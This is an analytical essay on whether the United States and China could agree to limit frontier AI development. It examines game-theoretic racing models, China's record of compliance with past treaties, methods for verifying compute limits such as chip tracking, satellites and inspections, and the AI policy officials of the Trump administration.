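Suppose the United States has the stag-hunt preferences, is uncertain about China's, and believes China will keep the limits with probability *p*. If the scores are treated as amounts, keeping the limits is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so keeping them is better when *p* is above one half. If the United States could discover cheating early and resume before it had lost much, being cheated might be worth 1.75 instead of 1, and *p* would need to be only above one fifth.

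The usual argument for a government to rank mutual restraint above winning is that winning might be a disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt because it could start a war, produce a system nobody controls or upset a country's own politics. In the paper's example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States stops. Leaving aside the benefits of success, the United States should stop if it thinks going ahead has more than a 20 per cent chance of ending as badly as China building it would.

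*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A simpler version with two evenly matched countries shows how the game changes with the stakes. In this version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each country *C*.

- If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5.
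- If one races alone, it gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and the country that paused gets −0.15*C*.
- If both race, either system can go wrong, so the risk rises to about 28 per cent and each gets roughly 0.36 − 0.28*C*.

A country gains by cheating on a partner who has paused only if *C* is below about 2.3, and by racing against a partner who is already racing only if *C* is below about 2.8. Below 2.3 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, between 2.3 and 2.8 they are in a stag hunt, and above 2.8 each should pause whatever the other does. If losing is scored −1 instead of 0, making it as bad as winning is good, the boundaries rise to about 5.7 and 6.7. These numbers are illustrative, and a government would act on its own guess at *C*. In this model, a government has less reason to cheat the more it fears the technology, and more reason the more it fears losing.

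Roussel and colleagues also consider what happens when one country is ahead. In some cases the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard, which fears it less, sees a chance to overtake. This is close to what Dodge and Hochberg predict. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level, which is worrying if the American lead is a few months. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, yet they accept that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited.

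Countries in a treaty also choose repeatedly whether to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that cheats gains one point once, then loses a point in every later period if its partner responds by racing. A selfish government might therefore comply, provided others would soon find out if it cheated. This reasoning fails if one period of cheating would decide the race permanently, as it might with a model that rapidly improved itself.

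### Whether China is racing towards AGI

China's incentive to secretly exceed a limit depends partly on how much it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, makes the strongest case that China wants AGI badly. The State Council's 2017 plan already listed general AI models among its research goals. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI, and in 2023 the city published measures that included computing power, open training data and tests for AGI. Shanghai followed with its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI, and in September Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

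Much of this depends on how *tongyong rengong zhineng* is translated. The term can mean "general-purpose AI" as easily as AGI, and a city that funds general-purpose models may want better factory software. Jamestown also treats the AI+ plan of August 2025 as a commitment to AGI because it mentions agents and foundation models, although the plan never uses the term. The plan's clearest targets are for adoption, which Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI* puts at 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

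China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a blog post, says this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets the cautious verb "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't yet convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the plan shifts emphasis from frontier research, the previous plan's focus, to productive use. The plan also calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, though the only risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

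Spending supports the same conclusion as the cautious wording. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for this year at $650 billion. Transformer reported that Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that openly aim at AGI, had raised about $2 billion by the spring, and found no move by the state to pool computing power for a national project. The absence of a state project is limited evidence, since Washington has no such project either and American companies are still racing. Spending is also an imperfect guide to Chinese companies' ambitions, because export controls limit what they can buy.

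The performance of Chinese models has made complacency harder. After the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, The Wire China called it a misconception that China's focus on economic use shows a lack of interest in AGI. A government can care mostly about industrial uses of AI while its companies try to build frontier models, and an AI treaty would have to restrain those companies. In September 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) still described officials as focused on wide domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

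Chinese statements about the dangers of AI have also become stronger. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article in November warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest such language in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

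The worst case for a treaty would be a company or government that expects a large prize from AI and sees little danger in pursuing it. It would have the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Those who expect only useful software have little reason to break a limit on the most extreme systems, and those who fear losing control have a reason to keep it. The *Qiushi* article suggests that this fear has reached people close to power, but one article can't show how much it would weigh against a chance to overtake the United States.

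Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They note that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. Their judgement about China fits the public evidence better than Jamestown's does, at least for the central government. The evidence for the companies is more mixed, and public evidence would not show a secret programme.

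In a stag hunt, believing that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's talk of an arms race is self-fulfilling in this way. The AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

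An exchange in September 2026 showed how little trust there is between the two sides. In one essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown that would require cooperation with China and for continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). From an American point of view, the two proposals are compatible because the chip controls are insurance against cheating, but to Beijing they can look like a request to stay behind permanently.

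### Five Chinese promises

China has a mixed record on five commitments it has made since the 1980s, though Dodge and Hochberg write as if its record were uniformly bad.

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, promising to lower tariffs, open some service markets, report its subsidies and stop restricting most exports. It cut its average tariff from about 15 per cent to under 10. Its subsidy reports were late and incomplete, with the first sent in 2006 and none covering local governments until 2016. Other members check compliance by bringing complaints, which panels of trade experts decide. *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (Bacchus, Lester and Zhu, 2018) looked at 22 completed matters and found that China had taken at least some step towards opening its market in all but one, which the complaining country had not pursued.

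Some of those steps came too late to matter much. A panel ruled in 2012 that China was unfairly shutting out foreign card-payment companies, but American Express didn't get a licence until 2020, by which time Chinese companies dominated the market. Dodge and Hochberg's complaint about trade fits this case well. China acted faster on rare earths, dropping its export quotas and duties within a year of losing a case over them in 2014, but it restricted exports again in 2025 during its tariff fight with Washington.

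The clearest failure is the Phase One trade deal of January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. Anyone could check this against customs statistics. *China bought none of the extra $200 billion of US exports in Trump's trade deal* (Bown 2022) found that purchases came to less than 60 per cent of the total commitment and stayed below their level before the trade war. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain part of the shortfall, and the targets were very ambitious. The Biden administration complained and kept existing tariffs, but imposed no new penalty for the shortfall. The Trump administration opened a formal investigation in October 2025, nearly four years after the deadline.

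In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The pledge had no inspectors, so security companies and intelligence agencies checked compliance. The American security company FireEye (2016), in *Red Line Drawn*, reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen from about sixty a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and other causes include American indictments of Chinese officers and a reorganisation of China's military. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. In December that year the Justice Department charged two men with a long campaign of theft in association with China's security ministry, and allied governments condemned the campaign,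 but the hacking continued.

The ozone case went better, after a bad start. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found factories whose operators admitted using the gas. China inspected factories and shut down illegal production. Park and colleagues (2021) showed that emissions from the region were back to their earlier level by 2019.

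Nothing suggests that China's leaders ordered those emissions. Factories were breaking Chinese law to save money, and local officials failed to stop them. An AI treaty could also fail this way, even if the government that signed it meant to keep it. The breach lasted about five years before anyone published evidence of it, which would be a very long time in AI development.

The arms control case is China's written promise in 1992 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. American intelligence agencies concluded that China then sent equipment for its M-11 missile to Pakistan. China denied breaking its promise, partly on the grounds that the M-11's range was too short for the guidelines to apply. The United States imposed sanctions in August 1993 and lifted them after China made a clearer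 promise in October 1994. In November 2000 the United States found that China had made further transfers, but it waived new sanctions in return for another promise and a published list of controlled exports, which China issued in 2002. American pressure did lead to more exact rules, but only after about ten years of disputed exports.

China kept its commitments best when the rule was specific, outsiders could measure its conduct, and breaking the rule brought little strategic benefit. A limit on frontier AI could be specific, but the work would be easier to hide than a gas in the atmosphere, and the reward for cheating could be enormous. Such a limit most resembles the cyber pledge, which China kept only partly and briefly. This record supports Dodge and Hochberg's distrust of an AI treaty without inspections, but not their estimate that the chance of success is essentially zero.

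### The American record

American governments have also abandoned commitments. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled that US tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed to a body that could no longer hear cases, because the United States had blocked new members until too few remained, and the ruling has had no legal force since. Dodge and Hochberg's charge that China uses its power to prevent enforcement also applies to the United States in this case.

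In May 2018 Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main nuclear limits. The United States gave notice in 2001 that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. It has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left twice, most recently in January 2026.

Most of these departures were open, and some followed the agreement's own exit rules. They are less dangerous than secret cheating because the other side knows at once that it has to respond, so it is fair for Dodge and Hochberg to treat the two differently. But China's leaders also have to estimate how likely the United States is to leave a treaty. If they slowed their companies and the next American president withdrew, they would have given up months of work and would still be short of chips. An American promise that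 lasts one presidential term is worth less to them than Americans may assume, and their doubts about it would make cheating more attractive even if they preferred mutual restraint.

### What a record of compliance can prove

Compliance records are a weaker guide than both sides of this debate tend to assume. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments mostly sign agreements that require little beyond what they already meant to do. High compliance can therefore reflect how easy a promise was to keep more than how reliable the country is. The cyber pledge may be an example, since Chinese hacking was already falling when Xi made it. China's tariff cuts served its own plans for growth, so they aren't evidence that it would keep a costly limit on AI.

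The same problem makes pessimistic readings of the record unreliable. Demanding agreements produce more breaches than agreements that require little, and a country may miss a target, as China did in Phase One, because negotiators set it unrealistically high. The famous cases are also the ones in which a country broke its commitments.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples have similar limits. They note that other governments knew about Germany's violations of Versailles and lacked the will to punish them. In June 1935, three months after Hitler openly announced rearmament, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany exceed the Versailles limits. This shows the danger of weak enforcement, but it is less informative about mutual restraint, because the victors had imposed Versailles on a defeated country that gained almost nothing by complying with it.

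Soviet compliance varied by treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report listing Soviet violations of several arms agreements. Three years later the same administration signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, after insisting on inspectors inside Soviet bases. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles as inspectors watched. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned.

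Reagan's officials distrusted the Soviet Union at least as much as Dodge and Hochberg distrust China, and they based their demands on that distrust. An American government could do the same with China by asking for inspections before it accepted any limit and keeping its own laboratories ready to resume work. If China refused, the United States would learn something about Chinese intentions without having slowed its own AI development. Dodge and Hochberg would reply that inspections of AI cannot work, and if they are right, the Soviet precedent does not help.

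## Whether cheating could be detected

With good enough monitoring, the United States would not have to trust China. If each side would notice cheating at once and respond, neither needs to know whether the other is honest, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Without monitoring, even an honest government cannot prove that it is keeping its word. The dispute over China's character is therefore largely about verification. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible", and their case against a treaty depends more on that claim than on China's record.

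### When detection deters

Suppose a government cares only about its own advantage. Let *p* be the chance that the other side detects cheating in time, *G* the gain from cheating undetected, and *C* the cost of getting caught. Cheating pays when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pC*

which is the same as saying that *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *C*). If the gain equals the cost, anything above an even chance of detection deters. If the gain is three times the cost, the chance has to be above 75 per cent, and if it is nine times the cost, above 90 per cent. Anyone who thinks that cheating could win the AI race for good is assuming a huge *G*, and so needs near-certain detection.

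A treaty can also deter cheating by raising *C*, what a country stands to lose by cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the most one side can threaten to withdraw is the value of the deal itself. An agreement that gave China access to chips or a say in the rules would give it something to lose.

In their model, monitoring must also be more reliable if a secret programme is likely to succeed sooner. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to a cheater, who loses that benefit if monitors catch the programme or if the new weapon succeeds and becomes known. Success is worth 50 points. Ignoring the programme's cost and any discounting of the future, if it has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors must catch it 44 per cent of the time to deter it. If the chance is 20 per cent, they must catch it every time.

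The second condition is that inspectors must detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. Suppose a forbidden training run takes four months and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in each month. They have a 76 per cent chance of finding it before it ends, which is just enough to deter a government that would gain three times as much from cheating as it would lose if caught. But if the other side needs a month to respond, only the first three months count, and the chance falls to 66 per cent, which is too low to deter that government.

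### Counting chips

The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the agreement would ban training another R1 from scratch.

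Under the plan from MIRI's team, governments would move their AI chips into monitored sites, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. The team admits that the plan would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information.

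New chips are the easiest part to monitor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher, the draft's lead author, guessed in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that about three factories make all the core processors, so inspectors could count what leaves each one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think tracking would work today, because nobody could build a secret factory for such chips and the parties could halt production if tracking failed. But they consider only the technical side. China is trying to build its own supply chain, and Beijing would have to let inspectors into those factories too.

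A registry could record who holds each chip after it is sold. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that both ideas need engineering work but no basic research, and cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining the location servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

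Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. The sites Epoch AI has identified house only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

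Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres use the same cooling units as hospitals and hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could fully rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Their employer, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns on the dangers of AI, so this finding runs against its interests. For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

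How much a hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. The table shows how long such a site would take to exceed MIRI's limit and the limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It assumes each H100 does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum speed for this kind of work.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
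|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it unless someone hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Looks much like an ordinary commercial building | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward features | 9.5 months | 790 years |

A hidden site of 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's limit on training computation before inspectors could get there. The higher limit would give inspectors months or years to respond, but it would also allow models trained with a thousand times as much computation. The strictest agreement is therefore the hardest to verify. MIRI proposes making unmonitored chips themselves illegal so that inspectors can act before anyone uses them, but inspectors would still have to find the chips.

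### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors need to know what the chips are running as well as where they are. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds several that governments could use now, mostly simple ones. Cloud companies already record customers' chip-hours for billing. Electricity meters show when a large computer is busy, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Software that examines such signals has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

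Inspectors could get stronger evidence by rerunning part of the training. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals, and inspectors would repeat a short stretch of training on a computer that both sides trusted and check whether the result matched. Another approach is to build a secure meter into each chip. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they would not withstand tampering by a government. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He concludes that the tools most important to a treaty are the least mature.

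Secure chips also have a political problem, because American companies design most AI chips and Beijing would have good reason to suspect an American chip that reported on its owner. Both sides might more easily accept monitoring devices outside the chip, because each could examine them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two types, one that intercepts data passing between chips and one that measures physical signals such as power use. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect that governments could get around both the devices and the secure chips until research advances substantially.

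That research is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current into a chip matches the work its operator has declared, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record of all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used, but they would still need other methods to establish whether the work broke the rules.

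Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, and interviews with staff nearly as simple. Both depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering whistleblowers asylum and allowing inspections within 24 hours of a credible warning. These measures would help, but Chinese employees would still take a much greater risk than American ones. And as AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who could expose it.

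Ordinary site inspections need no new technology, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with them. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring on their own. MIRI's draft would begin by giving inspectors constant physical access to the chips.

Several imperfect detection methods could together be enough to deter cheating. If satellites, chip records and informants each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, they would expose 87.5 per cent of violations. By the first condition, that would deter cheating unless the gain was more than seven times the loss from being caught. But the chances would probably not be independent, because a government able to hide a building from satellites is also likely to choose staff who won't inform on it.

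### What inspectors cannot count

Dodge and Hochberg's main technical objection is that the same AI model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". This is a strong argument against a treaty that allowed civilian uses of a model and banned military ones, but a weaker one against a limit on training, which would apply whatever the model was for.

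Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe develop the objection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar and closely mixed. Inspectors of AI models, they argue, would probably have to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, whereas International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's military forces.

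One proposal is a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware or hidden digital marks. Members would make these standards a condition of sharing military AI with other countries. This might make later arms control easier but would not limit how capable anyone's models became.

Dodge and Hochberg add that model weights, engineering talent and electricity are no easier to inspect or cap than computing power. Operators routinely measure computing time and electricity, but the objection holds for weights. Anyone with access to these files can copy them, so no inspection could prove that a government had deleted every copy. A treaty could realistically limit the training of new models but could do much less about existing ones, so inspectors would have to detect a violation before a forbidden model had been trained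 and copied.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem for any limit based on computation. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 1,000 hidden chips 29 days would take them about three days two years later. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and account for smaller sites. Ansari also describes ways to improve a model without a large new training run, such as training it on a stronger model's answers or giving it more computing time for each question. Start-ups have already trained modest models across several continents over ordinary internet connections, which weakens the assumption that a dangerous run needs one big building.

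MIRI's draft would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs, and would provide for audits of selected organisations and interviews with researchers. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. It is probably the weakest, because a few people can develop a better algorithm without leaving a trace that a satellite or chip registry would detect. Without the ban, though, a fixed limit on computation would restrain AI less each year.

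### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls are a partial test of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. Nvidia had long denied that anyone was diverting its best chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had not publicly acknowledged this before. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

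Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief, said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also wrote that Nvidia had deployed software to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

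Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them. In his opening statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Dodge and Hochberg cite earlier cases. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted chips would go. Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

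These cases show that current enforcement is weak and slow. Megaspeed remained a customer until mid-2025, even with an investigation under way. Smuggling also makes a future treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would start without knowing how many chips China had. A treaty between only two countries would miss chips that their companies rented in a third.

But the record of export controls is weaker evidence about a treaty than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Export controls are American rules that China opposes, so Beijing has no duty to help enforce them. The United States has relied largely on sellers and customs officers, with no registry of chips or right to inspect buyers' data centres. Under a treaty, China would have to declare its chips, and an undeclared shipment would itself be a violation. The Chinese government could still cheat by protecting smugglers, but it would risk losing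 the treaty's benefits.

Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an AI treaty could make refusal itself a violation. A company that refused to show its chips would then face consequences even if no one proved where the chips had gone.

### Inspections that reveal too much

A government may refuse inspections for reasons other than hiding violations. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. Washington could not confirm that the programmes had ended, and this doubt helped lead to the 2003 war. China might likewise refuse AI inspections without planning to cheat.

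Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If, for example, deterrence requires a 75 per cent chance of detection, but the inspected country can safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance, no agreement is possible even when both countries would benefit from one. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing useful beyond whether a country was complying, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

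This helps explain which weapons countries have managed to limit. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without entering anyone's bases. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the 1987 missile treaty once both thought the risk to their secrets was fairly small.

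The United States and China could agree to limit very large data centres, the closest equivalent in AI to warships, and check compliance by satellite, with no inspectors on the ground. Such an agreement would reveal few secrets, but neither side would know what the other was training at its permitted sites. To find out, inspectors would have to enter places where the same chips might serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the army.

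*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, applies this scholarship to AI. It begins with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while Moscow offered three. Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

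Daley imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors watch them, without limiting how capable the models became. Cheating would be less tempting because either government could do the same run openly and would gain only surprise by hiding it. He thinks such an agreement is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A leading country that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival, so accelerationists who think the United States can win the race outright would probably reject even this agreement.

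He also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even summary records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. AI makes these inferences easier, and a rival could store the records and analyse them later with better models. The inspected government therefore releases less information, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the treaty there then demand more access, which adds to the inspected government's fear of spying.

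To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that pass on only what inspectors need to judge compliance, and that let the inspected country check what information leaves. He concedes that nobody has shown this could work against a determined government. He also wants supporters and opponents to agree in advance on how to test methods of evasion. Supporters would then have to say how large a secret training run their system might miss, and opponents could not treat every imaginable way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible. Dodge and Hochberg come close to doing that.

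The nuclear precedent for such tests is encouraging, but an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used. Daley suggests short rounds of testing for AI, starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises. Ansari cites a timetable under which secure chips would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, so any earlier agreement would have to depend on inspectors, satellites, company records and informants. Tests of these methods would not restrict what American companies could train. Their main drawback for the United States would be that China would learn about American chips and data centres.

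## How the arguments gained influence in Washington

The Trump administration rejected international control of AI in September 2025, when most methods for verifying a treaty were still only proposals. By then, supporters of fast AI development held several of the offices that set US AI policy, and their allies outside government were raising money for the 2026 elections.

### The people in office

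Transformer links Trump's main AI appointees to a small circle of investors and companies. Several have ties to Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, which sells AI systems to armed forces.

| Official | Earlier ties | Office |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Chief operating officer of PayPal; invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI | White House AI and crypto czar, January 2025 to March 2026 |
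| Sriram Krishnan | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House policy adviser on AI, named December 2024, left June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Thiel's chief of staff; managing director at Scale AI | Director of the White House science office since March 2025 |
| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp | Under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment since October 2025 |
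| J.D. Vance | Principal at Thiel's venture capital firm Mithril; $15 million from Thiel for his 2022 Senate race | Vice president since January 2025 |

These ties gave investors easy access to the administration, but they don't show that anyone adopted a view for money. Thiel's gifts to Vance came before the release of ChatGPT, when few Senate candidates had a position on AI. More likely, Trump wanted light regulation and chose people who already believed in it, many of whom came from the industry that would benefit.

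### Sacks after he left office

Sacks held a temporary position as a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work in any 365-day period. Such employees face looser ethics rules and may take private pay while they serve, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted in a September letter. On 26 March 2026, Sacks said in a television interview that his time in the position had ended, Reuters reported. He had not worked the 130 days consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026).

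Sacks then became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's science and technology council, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang. The council can recommend policies but cannot make rules, so his influence after March depended mostly on whether Trump still listened to him.

Trump listened to opponents of AI regulation in May. The White House had drafted an executive order under which companies would voluntarily give federal agencies their frontier models up to 90 days before release. The agencies would look for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses that hackers might exploit. Lawfare reports that the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

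Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, according to Fortune (2026). But he surprised White House staff by calling Trump on the morning of the signing, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported, citing Politico and other outlets. He reportedly warned that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, that a later administration could make it compulsory, and that it would hurt the United States in its race with China. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and Politico, reported that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had also called Trump with concerns. Musk denied any part in the decision.

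Trump gave much the same reason as Sacks. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June. According to Fortune (2026), the review in the new version would last up to a month.

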